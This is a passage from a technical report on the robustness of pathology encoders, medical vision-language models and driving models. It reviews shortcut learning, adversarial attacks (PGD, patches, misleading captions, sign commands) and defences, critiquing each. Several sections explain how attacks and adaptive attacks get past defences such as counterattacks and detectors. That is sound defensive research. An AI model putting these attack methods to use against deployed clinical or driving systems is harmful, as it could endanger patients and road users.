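Grisi and colleagues compared 20 pathology encoders with DINOv2, which was trained on everyday photographs. On Camelyon, DINOv2 had a higher robustness index than 12 of the 20, but it was slightly worse than all of them at recognising tumour tiles. Training on pathology slides seems to make an encoder better at recognising both the tissue and the laboratory, and in many encoders the laboratory has more influence.

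The researchers tested whether these scores predict real errors by training linear classifiers on data in which hospital and diagnosis were increasingly correlated. Encoders with higher median CRoMa scores tended to lose less accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.88 to 0.93 on tiles from hospitals in the training data and 0.64 to 0.85 on tiles from new hospitals. For hospitals in the training data, the robustness index predicted the losses about as well as CRoMa did.

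### Why correction leaves some of the problem

Stain normalisation recolours slides to match a reference slide. Batch correction adjusts the embeddings instead, for example by subtracting each hospital's average. Ebbert and Della Corte report that, in tests by Kömen and colleagues, using both methods together did not eliminate the loss of accuracy between medical centres.

Suppose one number in the embedding is 1 for malignant tissue and 0 for benign tissue, and hospital A's scanner adds 2. If both hospitals have the same share of malignant tiles, subtracting each hospital's average removes the scanner's effect exactly. But if 80% of A's tiles are malignant and only 20% of B's are, the averages are 2.8 and 0.2, so malignant tissue ends up at 3 − 2.8 = 0.2 for A and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for B. The correction reduces the gap between the hospitals' values for malignant tissue from 2 to 0.6, but it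 also removes some of the difference between their patients. De Jong and colleagues raised this objection to later corrections, since medical centres treat different groups of patients.

The practical effect may be smaller for some tasks. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tests seven AI models on soft-tissue tumours under controlled changes of stain and scanner, and reports encouraging robustness, particularly for UNI2, Virchow and TITAN. Results improved when the training data included a few slides with varied stains. An embedding can therefore strongly encode which laboratory a slide came from while a well-trained classifier head still gives the right diagnosis.

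### Nine slides from one hospital

Ebbert and Della Corte's benchmark tests whether encoders also capture information specific to individual slides. It uses prostate biopsies from nine patients, one per patient, all from the same hospital, so differences between hospitals can't affect the result. The 2,770 tiles show benign tissue or cancer of Gleason pattern 3, 4 or 5, a grade based on gland structure. The difference between patterns 3 and 4 can determine whether a patient is treated or only monitored.

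A classifier could identify which slide a tile came from using only its embedding, with 81% to 90% accuracy, compared with 11% by chance. Accuracy stayed high without colour, so the encoders also record texture or other details of each slide. Across seven encoders, grading accuracy was 72% to 80% when the classifier was trained on other tiles from the same slide, but only 47% to 60% on a new slide. Ebbert and Della Corte attribute this gap of 20 to 27 points to slide-specific features.

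Part of the gap arises simply because the mix of grades differs between slides. Always giving the most common answer for each slide would average 55% accuracy, while always answering "pattern 4", the most common grade overall, would average 46%. A classifier could show this 9-point gap without using the image at all. Four of the seven encoders scored below 48% on new slides, barely better than always answering "pattern 4". The study also reports median accuracies of about 70% to 80% for individual new slides, which are hard to reconcile with such low averages.

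HistoEncoder, trained only on prostate tissue, was the most accurate at grading new slides (60%), but slides were also easiest to identify from its embeddings (90%). Specialising in one organ may have helped with both. However, HistoEncoder received tiles of 512 × 512 pixels and the others 224 × 224, so some of its advantage could come from having more tissue in each tile. Virchow2 was the model least influenced by the hospital on de Jong and colleagues' index, yet it had the joint lowest accuracy at grading slides from new patients.

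### Shortcuts and patient groups in radiology

X-rays and CT scans contain similar cues, including labels, tubes and traces of the imaging machine. Juodelyte and colleagues showed that a small tag in the corner of a scan could reverse the predictions of older convolutional networks about which patients had a lung mass.

A shortcut learned by a model can affect some groups of patients more than others. Hospitals often use portable X-ray machines for patients who are too ill to stand. A model that treats the look of a portable image as a sign of disease would raise false alarms for people who can't stand for some other reason, such as a disability. Overall accuracy could hide this. If a model is right for 90% of 900 patients but only 60% of another 100, its overall accuracy is still 87%.

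A gap between groups does not prove that a model uses a shortcut. The chest X-ray models in *From Adults to Children* varied in how well they performed on children, but children's anatomy also differs from that of the adults in the training data. To separate the causes, researchers would need to change the suspected cue while keeping the patient the same, as Juodelyte and colleagues did with the tag.

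### Driving with the camera removed

A driving model can rely on the car's past movement instead of the camera. *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Impromptu-VLA, a 3-billion-parameter model built on Qwen2.5-VL. The model receives one front-camera image and a text prompt that contains the car's current motion and its history over the past three seconds. The researchers removed or degraded the image and left the text unchanged.

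| Camera image | Open-loop error | Closed-loop safety score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.311 m | 1.555 | 76.6% |
| Replaced by random noise | 0.323 m | 1.471 | 73.7% |
| Removed | 0.333 m | 1.328 | 79.3% |
| Strongest loss of resolution | 0.319 m | 1.066 | 85.0% |
| Large blocks shuffled | 0.325 m | 1.680 | 73.1% |

Without any image, the open-loop error rose by only 2 centimetres, or 7.1%. Such a small rise is plausible because ordinary driving is so regular. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and the driver slows by 0.1 metres per second every second. A program that assumes constant speed would be wrong by 5, 20 and 45 centimetres after one, two and three seconds, an average of 23 centimetres. If the driver brakes hard for a pedestrian in one scene out of 100, and the program's average error there is 9 metres, its overall average rises only to about 32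 centimetres. The average error would stay low even though the program would have hit the pedestrian.

The closed-loop test uses the NeuroNCAP simulator and includes dangerous scenes of this kind. Removing the image lowered the safety score by 14.6%. In one scene with a stationary vehicle ahead, the model began to slow down when it had the image but did not react without it.

Even with a normal image, however, the model collided in more than three-quarters of the scenarios, so its safety could not get much worse. Lowering the resolution did more damage than removing the image altogether, which suggests that the model does use the camera in the simulator and that a degraded picture can mislead it. This fits poorly with He and colleagues' suggestion that having some visual input matters more than its detail. The higher score with shuffled blocks may reflect more cautious driving, as they propose,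 but they give no confidence intervals, so it may also be chance.

These results come from one model. Alpamayo also receives the car's own recent path, so a low open-loop error alone could not show that it used its cameras well.

A model can also answer a question from its wording instead of the image, as seems to have happened with the driving-theory questions that Mammen and colleagues used.

### Whether these failures predict adversarial weakness

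An encoder can ignore ordinary differences between hospitals and still be easy to attack. If another laboratory's stain raises the first two pixels by 0.1 and lowers the third by 0.1, the output of the three-pixel encoder with weights (3, −2, 1) changes by 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0. An attacker who can change each pixel by the same amount can choose the most damaging combination, raising the first and third pixels and lowering the second, which moves the output by 0.6.

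Filiot and colleagues tested ten pathology encoders on the PathoROB index, which measures robustness to differences between hospitals, and on the adversarial test from another benchmark, THUNDER. The rank correlation between robustness to hospitals and resistance to attack, calculated from their figures, is only 0.22. H-Optimus-0 had the fourth-highest index but the worst attack score, while Phikon had the second-lowest index but the fourth-best attack score. Ten encoders are too few to rule out a stronger link, but the index is not a substitute for an adversarial test.

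The same researchers, who work for the company Waiv, then fine-tuned the encoders to reduce the influence of stain and scanner. The average index rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and all ten attack scores improved. Training for one kind of robustness may therefore help with the other, but a larger gain in one did not always come with a larger gain in the other. Phikon-v2's index rose most, from 0.47 to 0.81, while its attack score improved only from 41.9 to 38.8. Virchow2's index rose from 0.86 to 0.92, while its attack score fell from 31.1 to 7.7. This fall is so much larger than the others that the attack's search may have worked poorly on the fine-tuned model. A stronger attack adapted to that model could test this.

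The type of corruption also matters. For the JEPA chest X-ray encoders, a noise test would have predicted which one the attacks affected most, but a brightness test would have predicted the wrong ones.

A model that hardly uses its image can pass both kinds of test. If a driving model plans mainly from the car's past speed, an adversarial patch at the roadside has little effect on the plan, but so does a pedestrian. In pathology, relying on the wrong cue could instead make an attack easier. Someone who knew that a model associated one hospital's stain with healthy tissue could try recolouring a slide to match that stain, without having access to the model's weights or searching for a perturbation.

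## Defences and what they cost

Developers can defend a specialised model during training, in its image encoder, on each input before the model reads it, or while the model computes its answer. This report has already covered some narrower repairs: the text cleaner for Alpamayo's prompt, the retraining of infected prompts, and the check of medical answers against a knowledge graph. The defences below address altered images and misleading text more broadly. Most of them reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, add computing time, or both, and most of the evidence for them comes from the teams that built them.

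### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss low even after an attacker has altered each image:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights and 𝔼 for the average over training examples. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which developers solve approximately by running PGD on each batch. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the images PGD has altered. A PGD step takes about as much computation as a training step, so using five per batch multiplies the total computation by roughly six.

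Suppose a scan with three pixels, valued 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, shows disease. A model reports disease when its score, a weighted sum of the pixels, is above zero. The weights (3, −2, 1) give a score of 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5, and the weights (1, 0, 1) give 0.3. Ordinary training would favour the first set because it gives the higher score. But an attacker who can change each pixel by up to ε = 0.1 can lower the first score by 0.6, to −0.1, which hides the disease, and the second by only 0.2, to 0.1. Adversarial training would therefore favour the second set. However, that model ignores the middle pixel and will do worse on any scan where that pixel matters.

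### SafeMed-R1

*SafeMed-R1* adversarially trained LoRA versions of Qwen3-VL-4B, a general VLM, on 71,333 multiple-choice questions about eight kinds of medical image. It tested the models on another 17,662 questions.

In the first stage, which is supervised, PGD searches for a change to the input that makes the correct answer less likely, and the model learns to give that answer anyway. Half of the batches contain altered inputs. In the second stage, which uses reinforcement learning, PGD searches for a change that lowers the expected reward. The model writes several answers to each altered question, a separate reward model scores their reasoning, and training favours answers that score above their group's average. For example, scores of 2, 4 and 6 have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, so they become −1, 0 and +1.

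The reward model scores the reasoning whether or not the final answer is right. The paper lists ArmoRM-Llama3-8B as the reward model, which is built on a text-only language model and so could not compare the reasoning with the scan. This stage therefore rewards plausible reasoning more directly than correct diagnosis.

The researchers trained one version to answer directly, using only the first stage, and another to reason first, using both.

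| Qwen3-VL-4B | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| No medical fine-tuning | 78.00% | 59.50% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, direct answer | 95.43% | 26.07% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, with reasoning | 94.25% | 25.14% |
| Adversarial training, direct answer | 92.77% | 82.27% |
| Adversarial training, with reasoning | 91.47% | 84.45% |

Adversarial training reduced accuracy on clean inputs by less than 3 points and raised accuracy under attack by 56 to 59 points. This is a very good trade-off if the attack was strong.

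The attack may not have been strong. The paper does not give the chance level, but with four options per question it would be 25%, almost exactly the accuracy of the ordinarily tuned models under attack. A strong white-box attack should push accuracy below chance, because it can steer the model away from the right answer every time. In tests by Hua and colleagues, PGD lowered LLaVA's accuracy on several sets of driving questions to zero.

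The reported settings don't show how strong the attacks were. During training, PGD took five steps of 0.002 within a limit of 0.01. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, that limit would be about 2.6 grey levels. But the paper's appendix describes changes to "input embeddings", where 0.01 has no fixed equivalent in pixels. The paper gives neither the limit nor the number of steps for the test attack. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only PGD on images, not other attack methods, altered text or attacks adapted to the model's reasoning. The 84.45% is best read as accuracy against an attack similar to the one used in training.

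They also conclude that explicit reasoning makes a model more robust, because the reasoning version did 2.2 points better under attack. But that version also had a second round of adversarial training, which could explain the gain by itself. Among the ordinarily tuned models, the reasoning version did slightly worse.

The table's first row shows that Qwen3-VL-4B kept 59.5% accuracy under attack before any medical training, more than twice as much as after ordinary fine-tuning. This is some evidence that specialisation made the model easier to attack, but the comparison is rough. The untuned model's score for every kind of image is a whole number, which suggests that it was tested on far fewer questions, perhaps 100 per kind. The attack may also have been better suited to the fixed answer format, which only the tuned models had learned.

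On 16 high-end graphics cards, adversarial training took 192 hours for each kind of imaging, compared with 144 hours for ordinary training. Over all eight kinds, that is 64 days instead of 48.

### Training against misleading text

The same approach can work for false captions and suggestions, and it does not need PGD there because developers can write the misleading text themselves. Guasch-Martí and colleagues gave their Aloe-Vision models one more round of training on 17,200 examples with misleading cues, about 0.5% of the number used in the main training. All of these examples used bone X-rays from a collection that the HEART benchmark does not include, so any improvement on HEART would have to carry over to other kinds of image.

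The table shows accuracy before and after this training. Guessing would score 41.67% on classification and 25% on choosing a box.

| Task and cue | 7 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, no cue | 59.6% → 65.3% | 63.0% → 66.6% |
| Classification, caption in image | 2.3% → 13.7% | 3.5% → 16.2% |
| Classification, caption in prompt | 15.0% → 43.8% | 8.2% → 51.0% |
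| Classification, user's suggestion | 41.6% → 50.2% | 75.0% → 63.5% |
| Choosing a box, caption in image | 66.4% → 75.3% | 4.0% → 31.0% |
| Choosing a box, caption in prompt | 10.3% → 58.5% | 2.9% → 57.0% |
| Choosing a box, user's suggestion | 26.3% → 68.6% | 19.7% → 54.3% |

The training carried over from bone X-rays to other specialties, and the models' scores on standard medical benchmarks barely changed. It greatly improved their resistance to false captions in the prompt. When the caption is printed in the image, both models score far below chance on classification, so they still follow the caption most of the time. They score above chance when choosing a box, though the larger model does so only slightly.

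Guasch-Martí and colleagues write that the retrained models consistently outperform the originals under misleading cues, but retraining made the larger model 11.5 points worse at classification when users made suggestions. Accuracy without any cue also rose by 3.6 to 9.5 points across the two tasks, so retraining probably also taught the models the format of HEART's questions, and some of the gains may have little to do with misleading text.

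A larger concern is that the cues in this training are false, so a model could learn to reject whatever a caption or user proposes. This would help on HEART but do harm in a clinic, where the doctor's suggestion is usually sensible. Mixing correct captions into the test would reveal this problem. Training and testing also used the same kinds of cue, so the results show transfer to new images but not to new kinds of cue.

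### More robust encoders

A robust encoder could protect every model built on it, as the bound by Nern and colleagues suggests. Three methods adversarially fine-tune CLIP's image encoder for this purpose. TeCoA trains it to match attacked images with the right class names. PMG-AFT does the same but also keeps the encoder close to the original CLIP. FARE trains the encoder, without labels, to give an attacked image nearly the same embedding as the clean one.

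In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) retrained all three on a small collection of everyday photographs and tested them on 16 other image collections. The attacker had each encoder's weights and could change each pixel by 1/255.

| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 61.51% | 2.70% |
| TeCoA | 40.25% | 26.54% |
| PMG-AFT | 42.30% | 28.76% |
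| FARE | 51.02% | 20.00% |

These encoders lose 10 to 21 points of clean accuracy, many times what SafeMed-R1 lost. Part of the loss comes from the narrow training images rather than the defence, since ordinary fine-tuning on the same photographs also lowered clean accuracy, to 55.80%. SafeMed-R1 also had an easier task because it was trained and tested on the same kinds of question, whereas these encoders were tested on images they had never trained on.

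A hospital could in principle replace the encoder in a CLIP-based medical VLM with one of these encoders, but Xing and colleagues tested only classification, and the language model would probably need retraining to use the new embeddings well. Filiot and colleagues' fine-tuning, which also improved pathology encoders' attack scores, is closer to clinical use.

Long, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust SAM*, change far less of the model. They adapt only the convolutional layers at the end of SAM's image encoder, and within those layers only 512 numbers out of the model's 93.7 million. To choose the numbers, they factor each layer's weight matrix:

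$$W = U P V^{T}$$

U and V describe directions in the layer's output and input. The diagonal matrix P holds the singular values, which determine how strongly the layer amplifies each direction. Training changes only P. If the layer multiplies inputs along one direction by 3, an attack that adds 0.2 there shifts the output by 0.6. Lowering the singular value to 1 reduces the shift to 0.2, but it also shrinks any useful signal in that direction to a third of its previous size.

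Long and colleagues built the training images with a new attack, because earlier attacks on SAM often worked only for the type of prompt they targeted. An attack aimed at clicks might leave the outline SAM draws from a box intact. Their method switches off the encoder's output channels one at a time to find those that matter most for both clicks and boxes, then alters the image to reverse them. At ε = 16/255, it ruined the outlines for both prompts on 75.6% of images from SAM's own training set, compared with 44.5% for an attack aimed at boxes and 3.3% for one aimed at clicks.

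Under this attack, the defence raised the average overlap with the true outline from 8.1% to 36.0% on those images. With box prompts and no attack, it lowered the overlap from 94.0% to 74.0%. The drop without an attack was smaller on VOC, the photograph collection that supplied the training examples, where overlap fell from 87.1% to 80.9%. A LoRA version lost more accuracy without an attack on both collections and was less robust to the new attack, but it resisted the two older attacks better on SAM's own images.

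The defended model still misses most of the outline under attack, and it may do worse than reported, because Long and colleagues do not describe running the attack again on it. If they reused images built on the original SAM, they measured only a transfer attack. An attacker could download the defended model and search for perturbations that work against it. The defence adapts only the last transformer layers, so a perturbation can still distort the features entering them as much as before. The tests also used everyday photographs and video frames, so they don't show whether 512 numbers would be enough for scans.

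### Detecting and correcting altered driving images

A carmaker that can't change the model it buys can't defend it by retraining. *NutVLM* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) leaves the driving VLM unchanged and treats each image before the model answers.

A detector reconstructs the image block by block and measures the errors. Small errors everywhere suggest a clean image. Large errors suggest a patch if they are confined to one connected region, or added noise if they are spread over the whole image. If the detector finds a patch, it paints the region grey, but if it finds noise, the system leaves the image unchanged and adds words to the prompt.

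To choose the words for the suffix, the system uses a copy of CLIP to compare the image with the prompt. If they match poorly, it adjusts the prompt's embedding in three small steps to bring it closer to the image's, with a penalty for moving far from the original question. It then looks up the nearest entries in the VLM's vocabulary. The resulting suffix is barely readable, and the published example includes fragments such as "thisvideo" and a row of exclamation marks.

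The logic of this correction step is weak because the system never receives the clean image, so it pulls the prompt towards the embedding of the altered one. The main attack in these tests, CAD, uses CLIP to make a dangerous scene resemble a safe one, so the correction could bring the prompt closer to the false scene.

On Dolphins, the measured gains are small. At the strongest level of whole-image noise, the combined score rose from 40.86 to 41.74. For patches on traffic signs, a separate score rose from 50.86 to 53.64. The headline improvement of 4.89% equals the sum of the average gains for noise (1.06 points) and patches (3.83 points), but gains on two different tests can't be added together.

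The corrective prompt raised the score on unaltered images by 1.80 points, about twice as much as on images with the strongest noise. This suggests that it helps Dolphins answer these questions in general but does little to undo the attack. Under the strongest noise, it also lowered the traffic light score from 59.03 to 54.77, which is a poor trade-off for driving.

Peng and colleagues also compared the corrective prompt with simply using grey masks against noise, and report average scores of 44.99 for the prompt and 44.80 for the masks. But one of the five values in the prompt's average is given as 46.83 here and 45.71 in their main results. Using 45.71 lowers the average to 44.77, which leaves the prompt with no advantage over masking.

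Masking patches is the more convincing half of the system, but it depends on the detector, which assigned the right category to only about 72% of driving images. After a false alarm, the system could mask a real sign or pedestrian.

Peng and colleagues describe the system as fast enough for real-time use. It produced 0.44 answers a second, or one every 2.3 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about 32 metres in that time. Removing the prompt step raised the rate to only 0.46 answers a second, so most of the delay comes from the rest of the pipeline.

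### Counterattacks at test time

Xing and colleagues propose a defence that changes neither the weights nor the prompt. They noticed that a small amount of random noise moves the embedding of an adversarial image less than that of a clean one, which they call "false stability". The attack seems to have pushed the image into a region where nearby images share the same wrong embedding, so the defence tries to push it out.

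For each image x, it adds random noise n and measures the relative shift of the embedding:

$$\tau = \frac{\|f(x+n) - f(x)\|}{\|f(x)\|}$$

If the embedding has length 10 and the noise moves it by 3, τ is 0.3, which is above the threshold of 0.2. The defence therefore treats the image as clean and returns it with only the random noise added. If the noise moves the embedding by 1, τ is 0.1, and the defence runs PGD to find a change of up to 4/255 that moves the embedding as far as possible from its current position. This is the same method as the embedding-distance attack, used here to counter an attack. Like that attack, the defence has no label, so it cannot direct the change towards the right answer.

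Against changes of 1/255, the counterattack raised CLIP's average accuracy from 2.70% to 39.17%, more than any of the retrained encoders, and lowered clean accuracy only from 61.51% to 59.75%. Replacing the counterattack with random noise of the same size gave an accuracy of just 3.86%, so the direction of the counterattack matters. The loss of clean accuracy was larger on some datasets, such as ImageNet, where it was 10.3 points. Against changes of 4/255, only half the budget that Hu and colleagues used on CLIP, a longer counterattack gave an accuracy of 20.63% and lowered clean accuracy by 5.5 points.

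The only medical collection among the 16 consists of lymph-node images with two possible answers. The original CLIP scored 52.02% on the clean images, barely better than guessing. With the defence, accuracy was 52.73% on clean images and 52.85% under attack. The lack of a drop under attack isn't evidence that the defence works for pathology, because the original model could barely classify these images in the first place.

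Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Diversifying Counterattacks* that the search for the counterattack is too narrow. The attacker increases the classification error, while the defender, who has no label, increases the distance between embeddings, so the direction that most increases this distance may not undo the attack. Their version adds a random component at right angles to the gradient at each step and carries over part of the previous step. It also averages the stability test over several noisy copies. They report better robustness than the original method on 16 datasets.

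The two teams disagree about the observation on which the defence rests. Jiang and colleagues write that adversarial images shift more than clean images under random noise, whereas Xing and colleagues found earlier that they shift less, at least when the noise is small. The formula in Jiang and colleagues' method applies the strongest counterattack to the images that shift least, which fits Xing and colleagues' finding and contradicts the explanation Jiang and colleagues give.

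### Guarantees and their size

Tests can show only that particular attacks failed. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the answer. *SafeMed-R1* describes one such method, randomized smoothing. The system adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs the model on each and returns the most common answer. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability of the most common answer and p_B that of the runner-up, no change smaller than

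$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. R measures the whole change to the image, as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.25 on a scale from black (0) to white (1), which makes an image very grainy, and the model gives the same answer for 90% of the noisy copies. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, the guaranteed radius R is 0.32. That covers a change of 82 grey levels to a single value, but only about a fifth of a grey level per value when the change is spread over all 150,528 values of an ordinary input. An attacker who changes every value by one grey level is therefore outside the guarantee. To cover a change of 8/255 to every value, R would have to be about 12.2. Even with 99.9%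 agreement, the noise would need a standard deviation nearly four times the whole range from black to white, which would make any scan illegible.

Computing time also limits the guarantee, because the system has to estimate p_A from a finite number of copies. Even if all 100 copies agree, the system can be 99.9% confident only that p_A is at least 0.933, so R can't exceed about 0.37 in this example. Each further increase in R requires many more runs of the VLM per answer.

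*SafeMed-R1* presents certified robustness as part of its defence in the summary, but its results include no certified perturbation sizes, and the researchers say the evaluation is currently too computationally demanding to scale to realistic medical work. The certificate also guarantees only that an answer is stable, not that it is correct, so a model that misses a tumour in every noisy copy of a scan would be certified for the wrong answer.

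### Attackers who know the defence

Without a proof, the value of a defence depends on how hard someone has tried to break it. An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. Xing and colleagues assume that the attacker has CLIP's weights but does not know about the counterattack. An attacker who did know could include it in the search:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x + \delta + c(x+\delta)),\, y\big)$$

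Here c is the counterattack that the defence would compute for the altered image. The defence's method is public, so the attacker can simulate the counterattack and choose a δ that still works after it. Averaging over several random starts, as in EoT, would deal with the random noise. The attacker could also look for an adversarial image that shifts normally under noise, so that the counterattack never starts. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks have defeated earlier test-time defences, and they discuss possible adaptive attacks on their own defence.

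Some defences look strong only because PGD can't get a useful gradient from them, a problem called gradient masking. Suppose a system rounds every pixel value to the nearest 10. Pixels of 14 and 14.1 both become 10, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The system is still vulnerable, because raising the pixel from 14 to 16 changes the rounded value from 10 to 20.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner demonstrated the problem in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). One defence they examined was to compress or smooth images before classifying them, which blocked or scrambled the gradient. To attack it, they ran the real transformation on each image but calculated the gradient as if the image were unchanged. Where the transformation was random, they averaged the gradient over repeated runs. The defended classifier's accuracy fell to 0%.

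An easier check is to raise the attack's perturbation budget. When Xing and colleagues increased it from 1/255 to 4/255, the accuracy of two older test-time defences fell from 12.01% to 0.53% and from 13.81% to 1.19%. Developers can also check that a white-box attack does more damage than a black-box one, and that accuracy reaches zero when the attacker can change the image without limit. If either check fails, the attack is probably faulty. *SafeMed-R1* reports neither check.

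Peng and colleagues call CAD an adaptive attack, meaning that it suits driving systems. They do not describe an attack designed to get past their detector, for example with a patch that the detector can reconstruct easily.

### Comparing the defences

The accuracy losses in the table are in percentage points, but they come from different tasks, so a smaller loss does not always mean that a defence harms performance less.

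| Defence | Threat tested | Loss on unaltered inputs | Extra computing | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeMed-R1 | PGD on medical images | 2.7 to 2.8 | A third more training time | By its developers, with no adapted attack |
| Aloe-Vision's extra training | False captions, legends and suggestions | Little or none | One pass over 17,200 examples | By its developers, with the kinds of cue used in training |
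| FARE | Pixel changes of 1/255 and 4/255 | 10.5 at the smaller budget | Retraining the encoder | By Xing and colleagues, on their own retrained copy, with full access to its weights |
| Robust SAM | Pixel changes up to 16/255 | 6 to 20 with box prompts | Training 512 numbers | By its developers, with no described attack on the defended version |
| NutVLM | Noise and patches in driving images | None on average | About 4% fewer answers per second for the prompt step | By its developers, with no described attack on the detector |
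| Test-time counterattack | Pixel changes of 1/255 and 4/255 | 1.8 to 5.5 | Several extra encoder passes per image | By its developers and, as a baseline, by Jiang and colleagues |

FARE has one of the largest losses, but its test is also among the most demanding, because the attacker could compute gradients through everything the defence changed. Defences with smaller losses might lose much of their advantage if their attackers could do the same.

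A hospital or carmaker would also need more than one defence. SafeMed-R1 was not tested against false captions, and Aloe-Vision was not tested against PGD. Combining defences could compound their drawbacks without adding together their benefits. When Xing and colleagues applied the counterattack to the FARE encoder, accuracy under attack rose from 20.00% to 33.85%, but the original CLIP with the same counterattack did better under attack and on clean images. They suggest that adversarial fine-tuning makes the encoder less responsive to small changes in the image, and the counterattack relies on that responsiveness.

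## From model error to harm on the road and in the clinic

A model's error can injure someone only if it lasts long enough to change a car's path or a patient's treatment. The other sensors and checks also have to miss it, and so does the driver or clinician. Most of the attack studies measured only the model's output, so their success rates don't measure how often an attack would cause an injury.

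Wu and colleagues trace eight routes from a developer's decision to a failure in practice. In one, a developer heavily compresses a model to fit a car's computer, which makes the model easier to attack, and an attacker gains control. In another, weak safety training leads a model to obey an order to drive aggressively. The routes are plausible, but the table that lists them includes no estimate of how often each one ends in a crash. An early step in a route can also fail. For example, dangerous orders in the text prompt had little effect on Alpamayo.

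### A chain of probabilities

Suppose someone puts up a poster designed to make passing cars accelerate towards a crosswalk. The probability that a single pass injures someone is

$$P(\text{injury}) = P(A)\,P(E \mid A)\,P(S \mid A,E)\,P(D \mid A,E,S)\,P(I \mid A,E,S,D)$$

The vertical bar means "given that". The numbers below are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Step | Hypothetical probability |
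|---|---|
| A: the car's camera has a clear view of the poster | 0.8 |
| E: the wrong output lasts long enough to change the car's path | 0.3 |
| S: the other sensors and checks miss the danger | 0.05 |
| D: the driver does not react in time | 0.2 |
| I: the car hits and injures someone | 0.5 |

Multiplying them gives 0.0012, or 1.2 injuries per 1,000 passes. A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to take over, so D becomes 1 and the result rises to 6 per 1,000.

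The calculation goes wrong if 0.2 is the driver's average failure rate. The formula needs the driver's failure rate when the sensors have already missed the danger, and the driver and sensors can fail for the same reason. Suppose visibility is poor on a fifth of passes.

| Visibility | Share of passes | Sensors and checks fail | Driver fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Poor | 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.6 |
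| Average | | 0.05 | 0.2 |

The averages are the same as before, but both safeguards now fail together on 0.8 × 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.21 × 0.6 = 0.026 of passes, compared with 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 if the failures were independent. The injury rate therefore rises from 1.2 to 3.1 per 1,000. If the poster stayed readable in poor visibility and an attacker displayed it only then, the rate would be about 15 per 1,000.

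Weather is only one possible common cause. Two checks may also depend on the same camera or the same encoder.

Experiments on driving models have measured some of these steps separately. The Clemson poster tests suggest that errors can persist over most of an approach, but they included no second sensor or driver, so they don't show what happens in the later steps.

### What lidar and radar can catch

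Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and radar measures it with radio waves. A printed pattern that makes a camera-based model overlook a concrete barrier does not change the barrier's distance, so either sensor could still detect it. Alpamayo 1 plans from camera images and the car's past motion, so a carmaker would have to add lidar or radar protection outside the model.

Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, similarly argues that if someone covers a stop sign, the car will still sense cross traffic and brake. This is a journalist's statement, not a test result, and it holds only if the crossing car is in view early enough.

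Distance sensors also can't detect whether a traffic light is red or what a sign says, so they offer little protection against an attack that makes a car apply the wrong traffic rule. Ismail considers signs with written commands more alarming than covered signs because, he says, the commands can make an AI bypass its redundant safety measures. The CHAI experiments he describes do not establish this for cars, because Burbano and colleagues scored driving decisions that models made from camera images, without a separate sensor that could have overridden them.

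Whether a camera model's error causes harm also depends on how the car combines its sensors. If lidar can trigger the brakes by itself, an error in the camera model can't prevent the braking. If one network receives both inputs and learns how much weight to give each, a strong false signal from the camera could override a correct one from the lidar.

### Choosing among Alpamayo's paths

A safety check can also examine the planned path. Alpamayo 1.5 can propose several paths for one scene, but its reference driver carries out the first. *AlpaSafe* (Wang, Guo and Shi, 2026) describes a small network that chooses one of eight proposed paths.

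Alpamayo computes a list of 4,096 numbers for each token as it processes the images, past motion and prompt. AlpaSafe uses the last token's list as a summary of the scene and combines it with each proposed path to predict the path's relative quality, its risk of causing a collision and its risk of leaving the road. It discards a path if another is at least as safe on both risks and safer on one, then picks the remaining path with the highest predicted quality.

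For example, suppose path A has a collision risk of 2% and an off-road risk of 5%, path B has 4% and 6%, and path C has 1% and 10%. A is safer than B on both risks, so the method rejects B. A and C are each safer on one, so it chooses between them by quality. AlpaSafe applies the same logic to raw scores, which are not calibrated probabilities. The method always selects a path, even if all eight would end in a crash, so a car would still need a separate way to stop.

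The researchers simulated all eight paths at three moments in each of 525 AlpaSim scenes. The path AlpaSafe chose led to an at-fault collision or left the road 4.93% of the time, compared with 6.41% for the first path and 6.10% for a random one. The average driving score was 0.564 for the first path and 0.573 for AlpaSafe's choice. Always choosing the best of the eight would have scored 0.625, so AlpaSafe closed about a sixth of the gap.

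About half of the safety gain remained without knowledge of the scene. When the researchers replaced the scene summary with zeros, the failure rate was about 5.65%, which is 0.72 points higher than AlpaSafe's but still below the first path's rate. The shape of a path alone apparently gives some indication of its risk.

Wang and colleagues call the results exploratory because they adopted the selection rule after analysing earlier outcomes on the same scenes. For collisions alone, the improvement over the first path was too small to distinguish from chance. The test also scored single choices from a stored set of simulations, whereas a car would choose repeatedly during a drive.

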